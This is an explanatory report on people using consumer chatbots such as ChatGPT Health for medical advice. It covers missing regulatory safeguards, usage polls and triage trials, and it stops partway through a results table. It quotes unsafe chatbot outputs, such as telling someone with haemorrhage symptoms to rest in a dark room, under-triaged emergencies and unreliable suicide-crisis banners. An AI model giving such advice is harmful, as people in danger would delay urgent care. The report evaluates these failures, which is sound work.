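# Consumer AI Used for High-Stakes Advice Before It Is Validated, and What Oversight Can Still Do

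## What safeguards does professional advice carry, and which of them does a chatbot lack?

People now ask consumer AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions they used to take to doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. Someone can paste in a blood result, an eviction letter or a pension offer and get a fluent reply within seconds. Much of this is harmless, but some of it is high-stakes advice, where a wrong decision can mean losing one's health, liberty or a large sum of money. No regulator has checked these products for this use.

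A general-purpose chatbot is one that its maker does not sell for a specific task. ChatGPT, the best-known example, which OpenAI released in late 2022, drafts wedding speeches, writes code and comments on chest pain. The older professional channel provides advice through licensed people and approved products. Over the past century or so, it has gained four safeguards, often after serious failures: licensing of people, premarket review of products, liability for mistakes, and records and reports that bring errors to light.

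### The four safeguards

Licensing applies to people. A doctor has to finish a recognised degree, supervised training and exams before treating patients alone. A public body (the General Medical Council in Britain, a medical board in each American state) keeps a register of doctors who have done so, and the law reserves certain work for people on it. The body that grants a licence can also suspend it or take it away if a doctor is dangerous. Lawyers work under a similar system, and financial advisers under a looser one.

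In premarket review, a regulator checks whether a product is safe and effective before a company sells it. The US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) this power over medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of high-risk devices must supply clinical evidence, while makers of moderate-risk devices usually file a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

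A review like this has to test a product against its intended use, which regulators judge by the maker's claims and the product's design. Intended use also largely decides whether device law applies at all. For example, the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, an insulin app, describes a prescription-only product for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician enters a treatment plan, and the software works out insulin instructions from it. People with type 1 diabetes should not use the app.

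Because UpDoc's use is so narrow, its maker could test for it. The developers ran usability studies with clinicians and with patients who had varying experience of technology and of managing diabetes, and the FDA reviewed the results along with the software documentation. That makes UpDoc a validated tool, meaning a product tested for a stated use on its intended users, with results open to a regulator or to independent researchers. The validation was fairly modest, since the FDA marked clinical studies as "not applicable" and relied on the app's similarity to an older insulin system.

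Professionals who cause harm through carelessness may have to pay for it. A patient can sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit and scrutiny from an insurer gives the doctor a reason to be careful. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, a licensed provider owes the patient professional duties and faces malpractice claims and regulatory oversight, whereas only a contract governs the relationship between a user and a consumer AI platform. Responsibility is less settled when a doctor uses an AI tool. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups are presumably worried that clinicians will otherwise be held liable.

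Records and reports get less attention than the other safeguards, which depend heavily on them. A court needs the notes of the consultation, and a licensing body needs a complaint with some evidence behind it. Device makers must report adverse events to the FDA, even for low-risk devices, so similar reports from different hospitals can reveal a fault that testing missed. Regulators call collecting such evidence after sale "postmarket monitoring."

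### One headache, three sources of advice

Suppose a 52-year-old man gets a headache that goes from nothing to the worst of his life in under a minute. Most sudden headaches are harmless, but a minority come from a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a burst blood vessel at the surface of the brain, which can kill quickly and which doctors can usually find with a scan. He needs triage, a decision on how urgently someone needs care and from whom, more than he needs a diagnosis. He should go to an emergency department immediately. Advising him to take a painkiller and wait until tomorrow would be under-triage, meaning less urgent care than he needs. Sending everyone with an ordinary tension headache to hospital would be over-triage, which wastes people's time and fills emergency departments.

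A man in pain might ring his GP. She asks how fast the pain came on, whether his neck is stiff, whether he has vomited or blacked out and whether he takes blood thinners, and she sends him to hospital by ambulance. She holds a licence, and the hospital's scanner went through device review. If she had told him to rest and he had died, his family could sue her and complain to the General Medical Council, and both cases would depend on what she wrote in his notes. The hospital also sends her a letter with the diagnosis, so she finds out whether she was right.

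Or he might open a symptom checker, a website or app that suggests possible diagnoses or gives triage advice based on the symptoms a user enters. He selects "headache" and answers a fixed set of questions, which in a decent checker includes one about sudden onset. No licensed professional takes part. The maker has at least stated a purpose, so outsiders can test the checker against it, for instance with vignettes (written case descriptions) of dangerous and harmless headaches. Whether any regulator has looked at it depends on the country and on what the maker claims. Where device law applies, the maker must report serious incidents, but it will rarely learn what happened to the man because hospitals don't send it letters about their patients.

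Or he types "sudden bad headache, what can I take?" into a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot has no fixed list of questions, so its reply depends on what he mentions and whether it asks about onset, and the same words may get a different reply tomorrow. No licensed person takes part here either. Commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026, so there is no premarket review and the device rules on reporting adverse events do not apply. The company may have a log of the conversation, but it has no routine way of learning that he had a haemorrhage.

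| Safeguard | GP | Symptom checker | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of people | Applies | Absent | Absent |
| Premarket review of products | Covers the equipment and medicines | Only where device law covers the checker | Absent |
| Liability for mistakes | Negligence law, usually with insurance behind it | Uncertain | Uncertain; the maker's terms disclaim it |
| Records and reports | Notes, hospital letter, complaints | Log of answers; incident reports where device law applies | Log of the conversation; no device-law duty to report |

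A chatbot without these safeguards may still be right and send the patient to hospital at once, and a tired GP may miss the bleed. The safeguards matter because they let other people find out how often each happens, and because they make somebody answerable when the advice is wrong.

### How many AI devices have regulators authorised?

The FDA has plenty of experience with AI. It authorised its first AI device in 1995, a pathology tool that the consultancy IntuitionLabs identifies as PAPNET. By June 2026 the Congressional Research Service put the total at about 1,450, with most of the devices in radiology, cardiology and neurology. In September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, gave a figure of over 1,600 in the same month,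 shortly after the FDA had updated its list on 4 September, an update noted in the FDA's *CDRH New* log. (Anyone searching for the list should know that the FDA (2026) has since November been replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" on its pages, under an executive order.)

The same spokesperson said that none of those devices used generative AI, which produces new text or images. Every general-purpose chatbot uses generative AI.

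News since September gives no sign that the number has risen above zero. In mid-September, DeepHealth announced clearance for a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The tool marks suspected abnormalities on an image, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), but does not write anything. In early November, the FDA was still planning its policy on generative AI and had received hundreds of comments from patients, providers and device firms, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* The press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), issued at the end of that month, concerns software that drafts radiology reports. A breakthrough designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and a faster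 review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

UpDoc is the one awkward case. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025, and in June 2026 the company announced it as the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing large language model, the technology behind chatbots. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, treats the clearance as a route that other developers can follow. But the FDA's summary never mentions a language model. It describes a conversation service, which takes the patient's readings by voice or text, and a separate clinical service, and it requires any later change to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same readings always give the same dose. The language model seems to handle the conversation while ordinary rules set the insulin dose, which may be why officials do not count the app as generative. As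 of July 2025, the FDA's public list did not mark devices with language models. The agency planned to do so in a future update and only encouraged makers to disclose them. So "none" is best read as none that the FDA regards as generative.

Through a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA also lets some generative tools reach patients without premarket authorisation while companies collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

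Part of the reason for the zero is technical. A tool that looks for one abnormality on one type of image has a limited set of possible outputs, so its maker can measure how often it is right. A system that can answer any question in any words may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, as the FDA acknowledged in an August 2026 discussion paper. In that paper, the FDA floated a "competency assessment" for generative devices, inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated, which would bring an idea from licensing into product review.

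Authorisation is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Since most cleared devices have not passed such a test, it is fair to ask why chatbots should have to. I think they should because the man with the headache lacks two protections that those devices come with: a regulator has reviewed the device's performance on a named task, and in most cases a professional stands between the device and the patient.

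### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate health space within ChatGPT. The company was already reporting that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Users can connect their electronic medical records through a partner company, b.well, along with data from services such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. The system can then draw on a person's own results when it replies. OpenAI stores these conversations apart from other chats, adds further encryption and says it does not use them to train its main models. Four days later Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, which lets subscribers connect lab results and data from wearable devices.

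OpenAI launched its health product cautiously, admitting a small group of users from a waitlist and excluding residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to *When AI Becomes a Health Advisor* by Nordberg, Holmberg and de Heer. The three Lund University lawyers suspect that European rules on privacy, medical devices and AI were the reason. OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and should support medical care without replacing it.

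The connection to his records could matter a great deal for the man with the headache. If they show a prescription for blood thinners, the system may take that into account even though he forgot to mention it. This makes the exchange more like a conversation with his GP, who would also see the prescription on her screen. But connecting his records adds none of the four safeguards. Even HIPAA, the American health privacy law that binds hospitals and clinics, does not typically apply to a consumer product like this one.

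During development, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians in 60 countries review over 600,000 model outputs, and it has published HealthBench, a benchmark that scores models on realistic clinical conversations. This is a serious effort, and more than many makers of health apps can show. It still falls short of validation in the sense used for UpDoc, because it measured physicians' judgments of the answers, not what patients decided to do with them, and because OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, which are the uses a worried person is likely to want it for.

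Public use outruns validation when large numbers of people rely on a tool for some purpose before anyone has validated it for that purpose. The tool may still turn out to be good. A high score on a medical exam is not enough to validate a chatbot for public use, because it shows what the model can do with a well-formed question, which a lay user may not supply. The purpose matters as much as the product. Lack of validation matters little when a chatbot tidies up the wording of a letter to a consultant, but when someone asks the same chatbot whether a sudden headache can wait until morning, it is doing triage, for which nobody has validated it.

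## How many people ask chatbots for health advice, and why?

OpenAI's figure of 230 million people a week is the company's own count, which outsiders cannot check. It covers one product worldwide and doesn't show who is asking or what they do with the reply. Opinion polls give better information on both questions, but most are American.

Four polls of US adults are the main sources. They put the share who ask AI about health at between a quarter and a third, but each asked a different question. The polls come from KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation; the Pew Research Center, in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026); West Health (2026), which worked with the pollster Gallup; and Rock Health, a venture fund that invests in digital health, in *The tortoise and the hare of care*.

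| Poll | Dates | Adults | What it covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health and Gallup | October to December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice in the past 30 days | 25% |
| Rock Health | 1–23 December 2025 | 8,000 | Ever used a chatbot for a diagnosis, treatment options, prescription drugs or other health information | 32% |
| KFF | 24 February to 2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Sought advice on physical or mental health from an AI tool in the past year | 32% |
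| Kikuchi and colleagues | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight listed health reasons | 34% |

### Why the figures differ

The West Health figure is the lowest, mainly because Gallup asked about the past month, whereas KFF asked about the past year. A gap of seven points is small for such different periods, which suggests that many users come back often. Rock Health found that 64% of the users it surveyed ask health questions at least weekly, but its respondents all answered online, in English and on their own devices, so keen users are probably overrepresented.

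The answer options in a survey affect its results as much as the time window does. In June 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 490 adults how often they had used AI for health information in the past year, and 52% said at least once, according to its *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools*. KFF's figure eight months later was much lower, at 32%. But 21% of Verasight's respondents had used AI this way only once or twice. Offering "once or twice" as an answer probably reminds people of a single question about a cough, which they might leave out when a pollster asks whether they have turned to AI for advice. Verasight asked another 510 people the same question with "large language model" in place of "artificial intelligence tool", and 49% reported using one, so the name of the technology made little difference.

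Differences in wording make Pew's two polls look like a trend. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,111 adults in October 2025, and 22% said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. The June 2026 figure was 34%, an apparent increase of half in eight months. But 59% of the October respondents said they never did so, as EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* reported. About a fifth therefore did so rarely, and including them raises the October figure to roughly 40%, higher than June's.

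Growth is easier to establish where one pollster has tracked the same measure. In KFF's polls, the share who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. Rock Health's figure doubled from 16% in a year. The research organisation NORC found 27% in October 2025 (Burke-Garcia, 2025, *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*). Its follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found the biggest increases among first-time users and people aged 45 and over.

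About a quarter of American adults now consult AI about their health in a given month, around a third would say they use it for this, and perhaps half have tried it. These figures leave out people who get AI advice without looking for it. KFF found that 68% of adults had used a search engine for health questions in the past year, and many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the results.

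### What people ask about

KFF's respondents mostly used AI to understand health information. Of all adults, 27% had used it to look up symptoms or conditions, 19% to explain a test result or diagnosis, and 19% to compare treatments. Fewer, 16%, had asked for help deciding whether to see a doctor. Kikuchi and colleagues found similar shares in a different sample, with 20% for lab results and 15% for deciding whether to go to a doctor.

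That last use, triage, carries the most risk. West Health calculates that a quarter of American adults is 66 million people, which would mean about 40 million have used a chatbot to help with that decision.

Fewer people ask chatbots about mental health than about other health topics, but many young adults do. KFF found that 16% of adults had asked AI about their mental health or emotional wellbeing in the past year, including 28% of those under 30 and 30% of those without health insurance. About 9% of adults had talked through their worries with a chatbot as they might with a companion.

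People may misremember what they typed, or prefer not to admit it, so it helps to look at the conversations themselves. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), all of whom work for Microsoft, analysed more than 500,000 health conversations that people worldwide had with the company's chatbot in January 2026. Software removed names and other identifying details, a language model summarised each conversation, and a classifier sorted the conversations into twelve categories. Clinical scientists labelled a sample by hand to check the sorting.

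General information made up just over 40% of the conversations. Nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms, test results or conditions, or those of someone close to them. Almost everyone in KFF's poll who had used AI for physical health had looked up symptoms or conditions, which is compatible with Microsoft's lower share because KFF counted people and Microsoft counted conversations. Someone who asked about diet ten times and about a lump once would count toward KFF's symptom figure, but would add ten general conversations and one personal one to Microsoft's total. The classifier also treated ambiguous questions as general. A question about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, could come from a student or from someone who has just started taking it, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues regard their personal share as a minimum.

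In other respects the logs match what people told pollsters. Explaining lab or imaging results accounted for 13% of the conversations about symptoms and health concerns, and new or unexpected symptoms for 33%. The logs also show habits that the polls missed. One in seven of the personal conversations about symptoms and conditions concerned somebody else, such as a child or an elderly parent. This affects accuracy, because a daughter describing her father's chest pain can pass on only what he has told her. Personal questions were more common in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed, and on phones, where people asked about symptoms and conditions at twice the desktop rate, according to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*.

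Copilot's users may differ from ChatGPT's, and New Year's resolutions probably inflate the number of questions about diet and exercise in January. Still, users of other chatbots very likely ask about their symptoms too.

KFF found that 41% of people who had asked AI about their health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. That is 13% of all adults and 19% of those under 30. KFF did this polling within two months of the launch of ChatGPT Health, which was still admitting people from a waitlist, so most of the uploads probably went into ordinary chatbots. Two thirds of those who had shared such information said they worried about its privacy, although only a quarter were very concerned. Older people are warier. AARP, the American organisation for older people, surveyed 1,031 adults aged 50 and over in February 2026 and found that 69% would not be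 comfortable sharing health information with an AI tool. People who have already uploaded their records have to rely mostly on consumer protection law.

### Why they ask a chatbot

Speed was the top reason in every American poll that asked why people use chatbots for health advice. In KFF's poll, 65% of users said wanting quick or immediate information was a major reason, compared with 41% who wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider and 36% who felt more comfortable asking in private. Another reason was timing, as 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Someone who gets an abnormal liver reading on a Friday evening, for example, might have to wait until Monday to ask about it.

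It is harder to estimate how many people use chatbots because of cost. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 22% of adults, or about two thirds of chatbot health users, turned to chatbots to get information at little or no cost. In KFF's poll, only 19% of users, or about 6% of adults, said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason. KFF's figure is the better estimate of how many people ask a chatbot because they can't afford care, since people who can afford a doctor may also like that ChatGPT is free.

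For some groups, though, access is a large part of the explanation. Among users under 30, 38% told KFF that having no regular provider, or failing to get an appointment, was a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% named cost. Yet health use is not concentrated among people with low incomes. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, while Rock Health found no meaningful difference by income.

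Embarrassment is common too. In Pew's survey, 18% of all adults had used a chatbot for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Confidence in the answers plays a smaller part. Only 18% of KFF's users said a major reason was that AI was as reliable as a health care provider. Most seem content with less than that. In KFF's poll, 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the replies, but only 19% were very satisfied.

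Britain makes a useful comparison because seeing a GP there is free. For King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), the polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 adults online in late March 2026. People who used chatbots for health could pick three reasons, and the most common were convenience (46%), curiosity (45%) and not being sure whether a concern was serious enough for a GP (39%). Only 11% mentioned the cost of private care, but 25% said they had been waiting too long for NHS services.

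### Which chatbots they use

In Rock Health's survey, 74% of people who had used chatbots for health turned to general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, while only 5% used a chatbot from a health care provider and 4% used one from an insurer (HLTH, *Rock Health Survey Highlights Surge in AI Health Use*, 2026).

The true gap may be wider or narrower than those figures imply. Rock Health's 74% covers ChatGPT alone. A further 15% of all respondents used Google's Gemini, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*, so the total for general-purpose tools is probably higher. However, Rock Health doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 4% are shares of users or of everyone surveyed. If they are shares of everyone, they should be compared with the 23% of all respondents who used ChatGPT, which is still much higher. Some people presumably had no choice, because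 their doctor or insurer didn't offer a chatbot.

### Do chatbots replace doctors?

So far, most people who ask chatbots for health advice don't use them in place of a doctor. More than half of the recent users in West Health's poll said they used AI to research health questions before or after seeing a doctor. KFF found that 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year, more than twice the share who had asked AI. In Rock Health's survey, users had more contact with health care than non-users in every form the survey covered, although the two groups reported similar health and similar rates of chronic illness. These users seem to take a close interest in their health and consult many sources, including chatbots.

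In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks through diaries and interviews. Patients used chatbots to prepare for appointments, to understand medical jargon afterwards and to decide whether to question a clinician's recommendation. The researchers had told them at the start that the tools were no substitute for professional care, and all of them were already seeking treatment, so the study was unlikely to include people who had given up on doctors.

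Other evidence suggests that a minority of people use AI in place of professional care. In KFF's poll, 42% of those who had asked AI about physical health did not follow up with a doctor, and 58% of those who had asked about mental health did not see a professional. Many of those questions, such as simple ones about nutrition, won't have needed a doctor. The age pattern is more worrying. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up, about twice the share among older adults, and young users are also the most likely to say they couldn't get an appointment.

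When King's College London asked directly about replacement, a quarter of British adults said they had used a chatbot for health advice in addition to contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 15% said they had used one instead. People could choose both answers, and some surely did, having asked a chatbot before one appointment and skipped another. West Health's finding therefore doesn't settle whether chatbots replace care. Few people start with AI, however. When YouGov asked 2,100 British adults in July 2026 where they turn first for health information, 8% named a tool like ChatGPT, compared with 26% for a search engine and 17% for a health professional.

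The most troubling finding in the King's survey is that 21% of people who had used a chatbot for health advice said they had decided against seeking professional help because of something it told them. That is roughly 9% of all the adults surveyed. Three quarters of those who had used a chatbot this way said it had at some point encouraged them to seek professional help. Some of the people who decided against it probably had a cold and didn't need a GP appointment, but others may have had something that needed treatment. King's College London did not ask how those cases turned out, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues could see what people typed into Copilot but not what happened to them afterwards.

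## How good is chatbot health advice when ordinary people use it?

Experiments are a better guide to the quality of chatbots' health advice than surveys, which show how many people ask for it. In most experiments, researchers give a chatbot a vignette and compare its answer with one agreed on by a panel of doctors. In a few, a member of the public reads the vignette and talks to the chatbot, and the results are much worse.

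### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to pneumonia, a clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can cause a sudden headache.

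Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a service on a five-step scale (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance), and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or the NHS website. Each group produced 600 responses.

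Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group did better at naming conditions. Their odds of naming a correct one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, but they still did so less than half the time. The groups did not differ measurably in their choice of service, which was right 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing. Both groups tended to choose a less urgent service than the doctors had.

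In their public summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues tell readers they are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. That is fair for naming a condition, but the chatbots made no measurable difference to people's choice of health service, which matters more for safety.

### Where the advice got lost

The models could usually find a relevant condition when they had the whole scenario, so most of the loss happened in the conversation.

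Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Across all conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model.

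The chatbots also often suggested the wrong conditions. They proposed 2.2 per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Some replies were confused. In one conversation, the chatbot gave part of an American phone number and also advised calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

Users then chose among the chatbot's suggestions, and did hardly better than if they had picked at random. Of the conditions in their final answers, 39% were on the doctors' list. A chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but users named one in their final answers only about a third of the time. One participant justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

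Two participants with the haemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributed this to slight changes in wording. But only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important difference. A GP would have asked about that. Even without that detail, the first reply was dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis.

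The participants were not ill, and they were paid £2.25. Real patients know where it hurts without having to remember a script, and they have more reason to read the reply carefully, but they may also be frightened or confused, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse. Participants who used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

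### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers often test a model's medical ability with exam questions before releasing it. Bean and colleagues collected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The person who writes a licensing question has already chosen the facts that matter, whereas users in the trial had to work these out themselves.

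Another cheap way to test a chatbot is to have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues ran 300 of these conversations, and the simulated patients chose the right service 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time. They did much better than the real participants, and their choices varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. The simulated scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing a service, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions. A language model playing a patient probably writes fuller messages than a worried person does, and it processes every reply in full.

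### Newer models and real symptoms

All three models in the Oxford trial are now more than two years old, and a common objection to such studies is that their results don't apply to newer models. In *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, the Oxford team responds that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The trial's own results support a stronger response. The models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when working alone, so extra medical knowledge could not have helped much. To do better, a newer model would have to get more information from users and make its best suggestion easier to recognise.

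A much larger study of people with real symptoms supports the first part of this. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), all at Google when they did the work, offered Fitbit users in the United States an experimental chatbot built on the company's Gemini model. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about their symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do, while the other four were instructed to ask follow-up questions.

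The researchers asked participants what diagnosis, if any, a health care provider had given them, and checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five. The four versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions that asked the standard questions doctors learn in training and those that chose their own.

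Breda and colleagues also conclude that the chatbot was more accurate than clinicians, but the comparison favoured the chatbot because the clinicians read transcripts of its conversations and could not ask the patient anything. Only 1,228 participants, fewer than one in ten, reported a diagnosis, and people who never saw a provider could not report one. The study measured whether the right diagnosis was on the list, but not whether people could pick it out or went to the right place for care, as the Oxford participants had trouble doing.

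*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) offered 5,960 American adults on the Google Health app a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two more structured versions. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and the people who had them more often felt prepared. Feeling prepared is a fairly weak measure of benefit, but preparing for a visit is also a safer use of a chatbot than deciding whether to see a doctor.

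Neither study had a group without a chatbot. No later trial seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with newer models.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that began at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, two days after ChatGPT Health launched. Members of the team typed in the cases, and no patients took part.

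The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as blood results. They then varied four details in these 60 vignettes: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. With two options for each detail, every vignette had 16 variants, for 960 responses in total. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide how urgent each case was. Every prompt required a single-letter answer, from A (monitor at home) through B (see a doctor in the next few weeks) and C (see one within 24 to 48 hours) to D (go to the emergency department now).

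On the half of the vignettes that had one correct answer, ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly on the least and most urgent ones. It was right 93% of the time when the patient needed a doctor within weeks, and 77% of the time when the patient needed one within a day or two. But it over-triaged 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, usually by one level, and under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

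The chatbot chose the emergency department in all 128 extra responses the team ran on textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). The emergencies it missed were illnesses that were getting worse but did not yet look dramatic. In one asthma case, its explanation included the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but gave this little weight because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

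In vignettes with two acceptable answers, reassurance from family or friends also raised the share of recommendations that shifted, from 3% to 13%. The effect was statistically clear but fairly mild, because only about half of the shifts were towards less urgent care and nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. The team found no significant effect of race or sex, though they had too few errors to rule out a sizeable one.

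Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. They collected 224 responses to 14 vignettes, based on seven scenarios in which a patient described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only 4 of the vignettes. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when the message also contained normal blood results.

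In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a senior member of the team calls ChatGPT Health's alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* suggest that the alerts are erratic instead, which still means nobody can rely on them. An alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts who had identified a method, and in 23 of 96 responses to those who had not, but all 23 came from a single scenario.

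OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

### What the 52% rests on

The 52% figure got a lot of attention, but it rests on very few cases. Only four of the vignettes with one correct answer were emergencies, and they came from two scenarios, each presented with and without measurements. One was an asthma attack that had not settled after four uses of a rescue inhaler. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. Each of the four vignettes had 16 variants, which gave 64 responses, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of them (51.6%).

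ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). All five ketoacidosis misses came from the version with laboratory results, where the blood pH was 7.31, just above the usual diagnostic cut-off of 7.3, although Ramaswamy and colleagues count the case as ketoacidosis. If they had pooled these two conditions with the textbook emergencies, the under-triage rate would have been 33 out of 192, or 17%. None of these figures measures how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. The 16 variants add less information than they seem to, since they repeat the same case with small changes.

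In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection, that real users do not make a chatbot answer with one letter or tell it not to ask questions. The team, mostly at Macquarie University in Sydney, gave the 60 vignettes to six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, twice each. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia.

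They kept the medical facts the same and changed the format. In one condition the models got the original prompt word for word. In another they got the same facts as an ordinary patient's message and could answer freely, and two language models then converted each answer into a letter. In a third they got the patient's message but had to reply with one letter. The table shows how often the advice on the four emergency vignettes fell short of the emergency department. (The free answers have twice as many verdicts because two models judged each one.)

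| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original test | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's message, free answer | Six models, patient's message, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 24 of 24 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
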